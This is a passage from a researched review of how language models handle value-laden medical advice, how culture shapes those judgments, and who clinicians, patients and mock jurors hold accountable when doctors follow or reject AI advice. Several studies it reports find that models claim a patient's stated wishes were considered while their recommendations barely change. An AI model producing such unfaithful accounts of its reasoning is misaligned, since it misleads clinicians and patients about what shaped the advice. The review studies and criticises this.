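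The acknowledgements are weak evidence that the models weighed the preferences, because Basu had instructed them to integrate any stated preferences explicitly into their reasoning. Basu then told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected its decision. In the chest case, the average change in its rating fell slightly, from 17% to 15% of the maximum. Two other instructions, one to score each treatment against several criteria and one to report its own default leanings first, each moved the rating in the expected direction for one more preference out of eight. With a single case, none of the differences was statistically significant. Basu ran these tests in February 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the end of April, so the figures describe versions that hospitals may already have replaced.

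### Working backwards from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had models choose between options instead of rating themselves. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two physicians reviewed each one. Every dilemma has two medically reasonable options and states what the patient, or someone speaking for the patient, wants. In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once.

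The researchers then inferred from these choices how each decision-maker prioritized four standard values in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Each option scores +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it violates and 0 otherwise.

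Suppose the woman of 79 in the second kidney town has asked to stay at home. Staying at home might score +1 on autonomy and 0 on beneficence, while dialysis scores −1 on autonomy and +1 on beneficence. To keep the example simple, both score 0 on the other two values. Subtracting the scores for dialysis from those for home gives +2 for autonomy and −1 for beneficence. If w(A) and w(B) are the weights that a decision-maker gives to autonomy and beneficence, the method assumes that

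log-odds of choosing home = 2 × w(A) − 1 × w(B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing home divided by the probability of choosing dialysis, so zero means the two choices are equally likely. If both weights are 1, the log-odds are 1 and the probability of choosing home is 73%. If the weight for autonomy drops to 0.2, the log-odds are −0.6 and the probability falls to 35%.

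The experiment shows only the choices, so a computer searches for the weights that best reproduce them across all 50 dilemmas. It needs many dilemmas because choosing home in a single dilemma could reflect a high weight on autonomy or a low weight on beneficence. The weights are then converted into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy made up 43.7% of the physicians' combined priorities. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. A hospital that chose one of these four would get advice that overrode patients' stated wishes more readily than most of the physicians did, and an ordinary test of medical accuracy would not reveal this.

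These percentages depend heavily on how people label the options. The two towns disagree about whether dialysis is good for the 79-year-old woman, so giving it +1 for beneficence takes the first town's side. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only two kept the same full ranking of values. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, and GPT-5.2 remained among the furthest away. The finding that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage for the weight it gives autonomy.

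The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of their votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and was no less consistent when the physicians were divided. A patient who doubts one doctor's advice can see another, who may have different priorities, but if every doctor in the hospital consults the same model, the second opinion may not be very independent.

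Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences that described the values at stake. Rewording them without changing their meaning altered three models' choices less than 9% of the time, and repeating the question altered them 3% of the time. Reversing their meaning altered 23% of choices. The models clearly responded to the values in the text, but about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the reversal. This supports Basu's finding with many more cases, although some of the unchanged recommendations may have been defensible either way.

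A model's priorities aren't right just because they are close to this panel's. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through American academic hospitals. A panel in Jiangsu, where doctors often let the family decide what a patient learns, might give autonomy less weight. Compared with that panel, GPT-5.2 might look typical, and some of the eight models that resembled the American panel might look like outliers.

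### Blame and the queue for a kidney

Decisions about priority also involve judgments about who deserves help. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) adapted vignettes from earlier studies in which people decided who should get a scarce treatment. Patients A and B need the same kidney, but only Patient B has a history of harming his health, through heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a "reasoning" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Each of the resulting 19 configurations responded to every version of the story ten times.

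People and models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale, but they differed on who should get the kidney. In versions where Patient B had since stopped the behaviour, 67.6% of people still gave it to Patient A. Models in reasoning mode did so 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, and most configurations nearly always chose at random between the two patients.

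The models rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, with an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9, so they weren't just failing to connect the two questions. When a model blamed Patient B but chose at random, its reasoning, where the researchers could read it, usually mentioned his responsibility and then set it aside in favour of fairness or equal treatment.

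A clinician can answer for that more easily than for a preference that appears in a model's output but doesn't affect its recommendation. If she sees the whole argument, she can tell Patient A's family that the hospital drew lots because the patients had equal claims, and the family can dispute that reason. If she sees only the part of the output that holds Patient B responsible, she may assume that he was given lower priority. Hosseini and colleagues warn that such partial agreement can create false confidence.

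Their results don't show that the models are wrong. The researchers note that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment, and that the human participants were mostly Western and educated. A community that thinks heavy drinkers should wait longer would disagree with most of the models' choices. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, and a community that thinks illness should never be a punishment would object to that.

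The models were also much more lenient toward Patient B when he had no easy way to learn that his behaviour was dangerous. Without reasoning mode, they chose Patient A 37.4% of the time if Patient B had known about the risk, and 12.6% of the time if neither he nor most of his community had access to the information. People's judgments barely changed. A model like this would favour patients from places with poor health education. Some people would consider that a fair allowance for disadvantage, while others would object that it has nothing to do with how urgently someone needs a kidney.

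### Do models flatten differences between countries?

Early studies suggested that language models make countries look more alike than they are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on moral questions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. The models' scores were less spread out, with a variance between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey. But the models tested were very small, such as GPT-2, and no hospital would now use them for advice.

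Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested models that are now dated too, and found that GPT-4o followed the survey's pattern across countries and topics much more closely than older models did. The correlation with the survey was 0.44 for Google's small Gemma 2 model but only 0.04 for the far larger Llama 3.3.

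In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the answers of people in a country on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, with no country mentioned, GPT-5.4's average distance was 0.343. It fell only to 0.336 when the model was told where the user came from, to 0.313 when it was asked to answer as a person from that country, and to 0.270 when it was asked to predict how such a person would answer.

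Asking in the local language without naming a country brought GPT-5.4's answers no closer to local opinion and moved Qwen's further away. Asking for a prediction of local opinion worked best for every model except Claude, which improved by about the same small amount however the country was mentioned. So GPT-5.4 can predict some of what people in Jordan or India tend to think, but this has little effect on its answers when a user only says where they are from. If clinical questions work the same way, adding a patient's country to the record would do little to change whose values the advice follows, though this is an extrapolation from a survey on subjects such as religion, gender roles and trust in institutions.

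A model that gives one answer can't reach a distance of zero when people in a country disagree. If half the population says yes to a question and half says no, either answer is 0.5 away from the national average. Moving closer to that average also may not help an individual patient, since people in one place can disagree as much as the patients and relatives in Jeddah did about withholding information.

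Professionals also disagree about whether a model's medical answers should vary with culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 people in medicine, anthropology and language technology. Respondents chose between giving the same scientific answer in every language and following the medical approaches of the culture whose language the question was in. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred the same answer everywhere, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German figure differed reliably from an even split.

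The researchers then had 11 openly available models answer as though they were these professionals. In the medical role, the models chose the same answer everywhere 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% of the real professionals. They also didn't reproduce the differences between countries, which is a clear case of flattening on a medical question. However, the survey question was crude, since someone might want the same treatment recommended everywhere but explained differently.

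### Clinical tests in other languages

When vignettes are posed in other languages, models' advice hardly changes in some studies and changes a lot in others. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* tested three models on 30 cases about imaging the brain and nervous system, each with a choice between an American guideline and a non-American one. Each model picked the American option 27 times in English and 24 to 26 times in French. A French-speaking doctor might therefore receive American recommendations without any sign that another guideline disagreed. As with Watson and the Dutch guideline, the guidelines could differ because the committees trusted different evidence, assumed different equipment or valued different outcomes.

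Language made more difference in mental health. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated depression as more severe, and were more likely to advise that a friend see a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. Bui and colleagues describe a similar result from Xu and Hu (2026), who found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression in Chinese relative to English. If the symptoms are the same, a difference in the severity rating looks like an accuracy problem, and respect for Chinese norms wouldn't excuse missing a serious illness. Whether to see a therapist or turn to the family first is more plausibly a question of values. When a model changes both answers together, it is hard for a clinician to tell whether she is seeing an error or a difference in values.

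The tests developers use to grade models can also contain one country's assumptions. Bui and colleagues describe work by Dey and colleagues (2025) on a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The chatbot's dietary advice lost points on the benchmark HealthBench for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and its breastfeeding advice lost points for leaving out American federal law. A developer who changed the chatbot to raise its score could make it less useful to the women it serves. Dey and colleagues didn't measure how well the chatbot's answers, or answers that would score higher, served those women.

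None of this work compares models' choices in value-laden cases with those of physicians outside the United States, so we don't know whether the models that resemble doctors in Boston also resemble doctors in other countries. The German and Spanish professionals in Bui and colleagues' survey answered a question of principle rather than deciding hypothetical cases. Chandak and colleagues list a cross-cultural repeat of their experiment as future work.

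### What a vignette leaves out

These experiments measure the advice models give but not its effect on patients' care, because nobody in them acts on it. A doctor might notice that a recommendation ignores what her patient said and overrule it, in which case a model that weighs values badly would do little harm. She might also follow the advice more closely than she realises.

Chandak and colleagues wrote their dilemmas with no obvious third option and little chance to postpone the decision, so that they could compare choices. But doctors often get around a dilemma by negotiating. The 79-year-old woman might agree to try dialysis for a month and stop if she hated it, and a forced choice can't show whether a model would have suggested this. The scenarios in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* leave out even more, because their median length was 18 words,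 too short to say much about a family or a hospital. That study, like the three main vignette studies, was in English, and it cautions that the use of English alone doesn't prove that a model has a Western bias.

The vignettes also barely address who should decide. Basu's patients all state their wishes in the first person, and none says that her eldest son will choose for her. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* notes that many Asian health systems explicitly recognise the family's role in decisions, and that in practice Western patients usually consult relatives too. The closest case in Basu was a patient who trusted the doctor's judgment and asked to be told what to do. That sentence changed the ratings less than any other, but the ratings measured aggressiveness, so they couldn't show whether the model respected the request. These experiments therefore test only one of the two kinds of norm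 mismatch, a disagreement about how to weigh outcomes.

### When the explanation reassures the clinician

Suppose the doctor in the second kidney town now uses a language model. He types in the woman's test results and adds that she would rather be at home than live a little longer. The model recommends dialysis, and its output includes a statement that her wish to be at home was taken into account. With the old program, he could at least see that nobody had asked what she wanted. The new statement makes him less likely to raise the subject with her again or question the recommendation.

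Basu's results give him a reason not to rely on that sentence, because the models produced such statements almost every time, whether their ratings moved by two points or not at all. Chandak and colleagues found something similar in longer explanations, where the models mentioned on average 86% of the relevant values on each side of a dilemma before giving an answer that rarely varied. A balanced discussion can make a recommendation look carefully weighed even if the model would have recommended the same thing to a patient with the opposite wish.

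The doctor could test this by entering the same patient's case again, but stating that she wants to live as long as possible. If the model recommends dialysis both times, her wish didn't determine the recommendation, regardless of the explanation the model gives. If the recommendation changes, he knows that her wish affected it, but not whether it was given enough weight.

Without such a check, he is less able to answer when her daughter asks why her mother had dialysis. He may sincerely tell her that the system considered her mother's wishes, but he can't say what difference they made, and the assurance may be false. He typed the wish in himself, so he had the information he needed to question the advice and can't put all the blame on the software. But if the product reports that a preference influenced the advice when it didn't, the developer has helped to mislead him and owes an explanation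 too.

How often this happens in practice is unknown, because none of the three vignette studies observed clinicians reading a model's reasoning. Some clinicians may skip the explanation or distrust it. The risk is greatest for doctors who read it carefully for evidence that the patient's wishes mattered, because the model almost always supplies such evidence.

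## Interviews and surveys: whom clinicians and patients hold accountable

When researchers ask clinicians who would be accountable if AI advice harmed a patient, many name themselves or their colleagues. It is harder to tell whether they think this would be fair, because "the doctor is responsible" can mean either that a court or a bereaved family will pursue the doctor or that they should.

### Clinicians expect to take the blame

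For *Should Physicians Take the Rap?*, Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith (2025), researchers at a medical ethics centre in Texas, interviewed 14 cardiologists and six nurses who coordinate the care of patients with implanted heart pumps. They asked about black-box decision support for advanced heart failure. Some thought such tools create a responsibility gap, while others denied this or thought it irrelevant to medical decisions. Yet all 20 said that if anyone was responsible for the use and outcomes of the tools, it would be physicians. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the clinicians meant that this was inevitable or that it was right, and they doubt that this view is adequate as an ethical position.

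The clinicians' agreement that the physician is responsible therefore doesn't settle whether there is a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports that people who deny such gaps usually argue either that everyone met the accepted standard or that someone responsible can be found by tracing back through the people involved. But the accepted standard would excuse a careful physician, and tracing back might lead past her to a developer, so neither argument explains why 20 clinicians would all hold the physician responsible. They may have been describing how hospitals work.

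In Jordan, clinicians spoke more openly about punishment. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 11 physicians, five nurses, three pharmacists and three other professionals at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. None of them knew of a Jordanian law on clinical AI, and they were uncertain who would be accountable if its advice contributed to harm. Several felt exposed, including the psychiatrist who could find no legal answer about the hospital's or the software company's share of responsibility. A senior cardiologist said that when a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient does badly, people will ask why the doctor didn't follow it if the AI turns out to have been right. Even if the AI was wrong, the doctor is still responsible as the professional.

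Several of the Jordanian participants wanted rules that would divide responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians, and protect clinicians who follow validated advice in good faith. Many said that without such rules they would stick to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. Because conventional practice is local, this might incidentally protect some patients from advice that doesn't fit their community's norms. But doctors who ignore a recommendation for fear of being sued can't explain their decision to the patient any better than doctors who follow one for the same reason.

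An intensive care nurse said she couldn't easily tell a doctor that the AI might be wrong, because nurses "carry risk but not authority". A nurse in a cancer ward said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, since she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself. Nurses spend a lot of time at the bedside and may be the first to hear that a patient would rather go home. In a hospital like the first nurse's, they may also be the least able to stop a recommendation that doesn't suit the patient.

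Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one National Health Service (NHS) Trust in the English West Midlands, 25 in individual interviews and 15 in focus groups. Twenty-eight of the 40 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability. These add up to 51, so at least 11 people held both views and apparently saw no contradiction between them.

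An administrator said the Trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, and investigates both the software and its users if errors recur. Clinicians worried that these logs weren't part of the Trust's process for investigating serious incidents. The logs could help show who did what, but they could also mislead. If a doctor rejects recommendations because her patients can't face another operation, but records only the rejections, an investigator might conclude that she habitually disregards the software and not realize she was listening to her patients.

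The English results offer little evidence about treatment advice. Of the 28 clinicians, 17 were laboratory scientists or technicians, and only six were doctors and two nurses. About two-thirds of all participants talked about diagnostic tools, and the rest about operational ones such as dashboards for managing beds. Many participants would rarely meet a patient who wanted to know why she was having one treatment instead of another.

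### What the different groups fear

The cardiologist in Jordan feared blame after a bad outcome. One of the English doctors worried more about answerability, asking how he could explain an alert to a patient if he couldn't see the logic behind it. A junior colleague worried about both blame and answerability, because a tool that reads chest X-rays might recommend unnecessary invasive tests, and patients might then blame him instead of the system.

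In Jordan, 17 of the 22 participants were concerned that AI could be wrong while appearing confident. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually easy to detect, for example from the uncertainty in his voice, but that a confident machine may feel hard to question. Some junior doctors saw it differently. One, in his second year of emergency medicine, found it reassuring to think of AI as a silent supervisor. He is presumably among the doctors least likely to notice when advice is wrong for a particular patient.

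Doctors in other studies give similar answers about who is responsible but disagree somewhat about who else should be. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* thought the company should share responsibility when a doctor includes its AI's findings in a report. In *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, which quotes participants from Norway and France, some doctors would extend responsibility to whoever recommends or imposes the tool. This suits cases of norm mismatch well, because the people who impose a tool on a hospital are often the only ones who could have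 asked what it was designed to maximise.

### Patients want a person to answer

Patients in the focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for every decision. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians agreed that responsibility would stay with them, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. One would have liked developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely.

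In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a study of potential users of a heart-disease tool, most respondents thought professionals should be fully responsible. Suggestions to share responsibility came mostly from patients, who proposed dividing it either between professionals and developers or between professionals and patients.

A British project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) used mock consultations to test how people would assign responsibility. In these, 21 NHS clinicians met actors playing patients with diabetes or patients deciding about a caesarean section (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*). The clinicians used what looked like a working AI tool, but the researchers had written its output in advance. The tool sometimes gave only information and sometimes recommended a treatment, and some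 recommendations conflicted with clinical guidance.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the 13 actors who would be responsible if the consultation led to harm. The actors named the clinician most often, then the patient, then the AI. Other clinicians read transcripts of the consultations and also named the clinician most often, though in fewer than half of their answers.

| Who answered | Whom they mainly held responsible | Other views | Source |
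|---|---|---|---|
| 22 health professionals in Jordan | No clear answer; they were uncertain who would be accountable | Several wanted developers and hospitals to share responsibility | *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* |
| 40 staff and developers in England | Clinicians (28 of 40) | 23 of 40 wanted developers or the institution to share accountability | Nouis and colleagues |
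| 20 heart-failure clinicians | Physicians (all 20, if anyone) | Some saw a responsibility gap and others didn't | Lang and colleagues |
| 13 actors playing patients in the UK | The clinician | The patient, then the AI | Lawton and colleagues |
| Clinicians reading the UK transcripts | The clinician (30 of 67 answers) | Some named the hospital, and some said it depended on the type of harm | Lawton and colleagues |

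In most of the consultations, the clinician didn't tell the actor about an AI tool, and most of the actors didn't mind. One reasoned that the doctor chooses what to pass on from the tool, so it becomes the doctor's advice. This is sensible if the doctor has thought about the recommendation and agrees with it. It is less convincing if she doesn't know how the tool weighs a longer life against time at home, because she has then endorsed a judgment she couldn't defend.

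The actors also ranked the patient second in responsibility. A patient who takes part in a decision can fairly bear some responsibility for it, but if her doctor never mentions that a program ranked the options, she can't ask what criteria it used. The actors' answers are only a rough guide to how real patients would feel, since nobody had been harmed and the actors didn't have to live with the consequences.

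### When the doctor disagrees with the AI

Shared CAIRE also asked a panel of patients to read the scenarios and say how the AI would affect them. The patients accepted that the clinician makes the final decision, but said that a disagreement between clinician and AI would leave them anxious, unsure whom to believe, and less confident in the clinician. If a patient then came to harm, they expected the clinician to be blamed whether or not the clinician had followed the AI's advice, but especially if the clinician had rejected it.

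This casts doubt on the idea that a good doctor will protect patients from recommendations that don't suit them. Suppose the doctor in the second town of the kidney example rejects the dialysis recommendation because he knows the woman wants to be at home. If she reacts as the panel members expected they would, she may wonder whether he knows what he is doing. He might then decide it is safer to agree with the program or not mention it.

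However, in the panel's scenario about blame, national guidance was unclear and the patient had no strong preference, whereas the woman with kidney disease has a very strong one. Her doctor can tell her that the program recommends dialysis because it would lengthen her life, and that he disagrees because she has told him she would rather spend the time at home. That may well be less alarming than hearing that two experts disagree for unknown reasons, but we can't tell from the panel's answers.

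The clinicians in the mock consultations also had trouble with recommendations that came with nothing to back them up. In one scenario, a woman had been through a traumatic birth before. More than one course of care was reasonable, but the AI presented only one because it had oversimplified her case. One clinician in the obstetric group complained that a bare recommendation had made a grey area look "very black and white".

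### Who hears the news and who decides

Researchers have mostly studied norms about disclosure and family decisions separately from AI. Mussie, Kaba and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 patients aged 60 to 87 and 26 health professionals in Addis Ababa in 2021 for *I Do Not Believe We Should Disclose Everything to an Older Patient*. The interviews covered how patients' religious beliefs affected decisions, how much professionals told older patients and what part families played.

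Some professionals described deceiving patients for their own good. One agreed with the family of an 80-year-old man not to tell him he had COVID-19, and treated him with garlic and ginger alongside an antibiotic and a steroid. The man recovered. Another told older people with HIV that they had a different disease, because they might otherwise refuse treatment. A third gave a man a blood transfusion, but covered the blood and told him it was glucose.

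Not everyone in Addis Ababa approved. One professional had met a patient whose kidney had been removed without his knowledge, and considered this a breach of ethics. Several older patients complained that doctors told them too little. One said that when patients refuse a treatment, professionals assume they are against modern medicine and don't consider that nobody has explained the treatment to them. Another said that other older patients were too afraid of doctors to ask questions. Doctors who rarely hear objections may think patients are content.

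Families could overrule both the patient and the professional. The only professional in the study who wasn't Ethiopian said this most plainly, and may have noticed it because it was unfamiliar. But Ethiopian participants told similar stories. One professional remembered a woman who refused an amputation until her family wore her down. A patient had come to the hospital that day only because her daughter begged her to.

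Money explains part of this. One older patient laughed as he described obeying his younger son, who pays for his treatment. Mussie and colleagues suggest that health insurance might give older patients more say, which implies that some of what looks like a norm about who decides is a consequence of who pays. *Communicative challenges among physicians, patients, and family caregivers in cancer care*, an earlier Ethiopian study, reports that staff who tell a patient something her family wants to hide may damage their relationship with the relatives who make her treatment possible.

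In Saudi Arabia, *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* described the patient as an "extended individual" whose relatives share in decisions. Alfahmi (2022), in *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, argues against taking that idea too far. She once looked after an elderly woman dying of bowel cancer whose children had told her that she had a treatable infection and would soon go home. The woman died without a chance to settle her affairs or say goodbye, and nobody blamed the family or the staff.

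Alfahmi argues from Islamic principles rather than Western ideas about autonomy. Islamic law respects local custom only where the two don't conflict, and it forbids lying, even for a kind purpose. It also holds that actions should protect religion, life, lineage, intellect and wealth, and a dying woman who thinks she has an infection can't put her spiritual or financial affairs in order. Alfahmi therefore concludes that hiding the truth does such patients more harm than good. She would let patients choose to hand decisions to their families, and let doctors delay some bad news when a patient isn't dying and the shock could be dangerous. Her paper is an ethical argument, not a survey, but she cites Saudi interviews in which most patients wanted to know their diagnosis and prognosis. Most also wanted their families to share in decisions without hiding information from the patient.

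At the hospital in Jeddah, Malli and colleagues found that 90.5% of participants preferred straightforward disclosure of a cancer diagnosis, including 99.3% of the health professionals. The professionals were also more willing than patients and relatives to go against a family that wanted to hide a diagnosis. But only 6.7% of the professionals supported telling patients about a poor prognosis, compared with 36.3% of patients and relatives and 25.3% of the general public.

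This matters for AI advice because patients often need the forecast to understand the recommendation. If a doctor won't tell a woman that dialysis would probably add only a little time to her life, he can't ask her whether that time is worth the weeks she would spend on a ward.

People within one country also differ in how much information they want. *Culture sensitive care in oncology care settings in Jordan* reports that some patients and carers wanted a doctor to go through every step with them, while others wanted only an overview. One participant sometimes preferred the doctor to tell the family what to do, but at other times, especially before serious decisions, he wanted to ask questions and be involved, so a hospital that recorded his preference only once would sometimes get it wrong.

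### What advice about one patient leaves out

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman in Addis Ababa has a badly infected foot. A program correctly predicts that she will live longer if it is amputated, and recommends amputation. She believes she should die with her body whole, a belief some Orthodox Christian patients expressed to professionals in the Ethiopian study. Her family has told her the infection is minor. Her son, who lives in another town, pays for her treatment and wants the operation.

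A better program could take into account how much an intact body matters to the patient, if someone entered that information. But its recommendation would still assume that she knows what is wrong with her and that the decision is hers. The son's money and the family's secret determine whom the doctor has to persuade and what he can say, but they don't change how good or bad an amputation would be for her.

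The doctor may owe explanations to more than one person, and they may need to be different. The son might accept that the operation will give his mother more years of life, but she might not think those years worth having. If the doctor also keeps up the story about a minor infection, he can't give her any honest reason for removing her foot. He can tell her to trust him or that the computer recommends it, but neither explains why she needs the operation.

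Hiding a diagnosis can also prevent anyone from asking for an explanation. The man who thought he was receiving glucose couldn't ask why he needed blood, and the woman Alfahmi looked after couldn't ask why nobody was treating her cancer. An explanation may still be due in such cases, but a hospital that counted complaints would find nothing wrong. AI didn't create this problem, but could make it harder to notice if a doctor takes the absence of objections as a sign that the AI's recommendations suit his patients.

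### The question the interviewers left out

We can't conclude from the interviews that clinicians in Jordan worry more about the law than those in England, although they sounded more worried. Half of the Jordanian sample were physicians, while the English sample was mostly other staff. The two groups also discussed different tools, and many of the Jordanians were imagining tools they had never used. One general practitioner said he couldn't tell whether he would trust AI in a clinic because he had never seen any. People who agree to spend an hour talking about AI may also have stronger views than their colleagues. A larger survey of 605 professionals in Jordan, cited in the interview study, found generally optimistic attitudes and moderate concern about risks.

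As far as their published descriptions show, none of these studies included a direct question about who should be accountable for accurate advice that conflicts with local norms. The Jordanian interviewers' core questions covered trust, accuracy, accountability, privacy, training and the health system's readiness. The English interviewers asked about accountability when AI advice differs from clinical judgment, which is a separate issue because a doctor's judgment can also differ from what a patient wants. The heart-failure study was about opaque tools. The interviewer in Addis Ababa asked about religion, disclosure and families, but the study wasn't about AI.

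Some of the Jordanian participants did raise local differences. An infectious disease specialist warned that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so a tool trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist described a tool that had suggested a standard dose for a patient also taking herbal remedies. These are accuracy problems that better data would fix. The same pharmacist came closer to describing norm mismatch when explaining which decisions should stay with people. One was whether to accept the risk of a drug interaction given the patient's priorities, which the pharmacist would never leave to a system that hadn't "spoken to the family".

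## Legal rules and mock-jury experiments: who is blamed for following or rejecting AI advice

The cardiologist in Jordan who expected blame for rejecting AI advice that later proved right had no court ruling to rely on. Courts have decided very few such cases, and most malpractice claims settle in private. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases, varying a detail or two to see whether the verdict changes.

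### When the AI saw the bleed and the radiologist didn't

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient therefore received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage. Each of the 282 jurors read one of two versions, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the warning.

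The jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the images once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist had read them twice. The AI's warning, the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

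Jurors may have given the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it, rather than for the extra effort. The preprint leaves both explanations open. If jurors valued the independent opinion, they might give similar credit to a doctor who asks about a patient's priorities before opening the program. That is a guess, because no juror in this study had to consider what a patient wanted.

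Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November story for the news site Axios, that rejecting AI advice could make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice case. Its figures come from an earlier experiment by the same team, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The 1,334 participants read about either the missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. Some were told that no AI was used, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it.

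In the brain case, 56.3% of mock jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50.0% when the AI also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI found it, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary. In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI found the cancer, compared with about 65% in the other two conditions. A radiologist who misses an abnormality may therefore be more likely to lose a lawsuit if an AI found it than if there was no AI.

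Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the problem, telling some jurors that only 1% of its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient to 34.0% in the brain case and 56.4% in the lung case. Jurors presumably thought that a bleed must be hard to see if such a reliable system had missed it. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the error rates had made jurors "more radiologist friendly".

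If the doctor in the second kidney town rejected the dialysis recommendation because his patient wanted to be at home, error rates wouldn't help him, because the program's forecast for her was correct. Evidence that the program is usually correct might even make his decision look worse, unless someone explained to the jury that he accepted the program's forecast.

### Advice about treatment

Two other experiments are closer to the dialysis case because they concern a recommendation to treat. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a program recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommended dose is either standard (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as high, and the physician either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the woman in every version. Participants rated from 1 to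 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany and with physicians at four German academic hospitals. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning that the decision seemed more reasonable. (The paper prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

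| Advice and response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the three newer groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. German physicians also saw little difference between accepting standard and unusual advice, which matters because physicians like them advise German courts.

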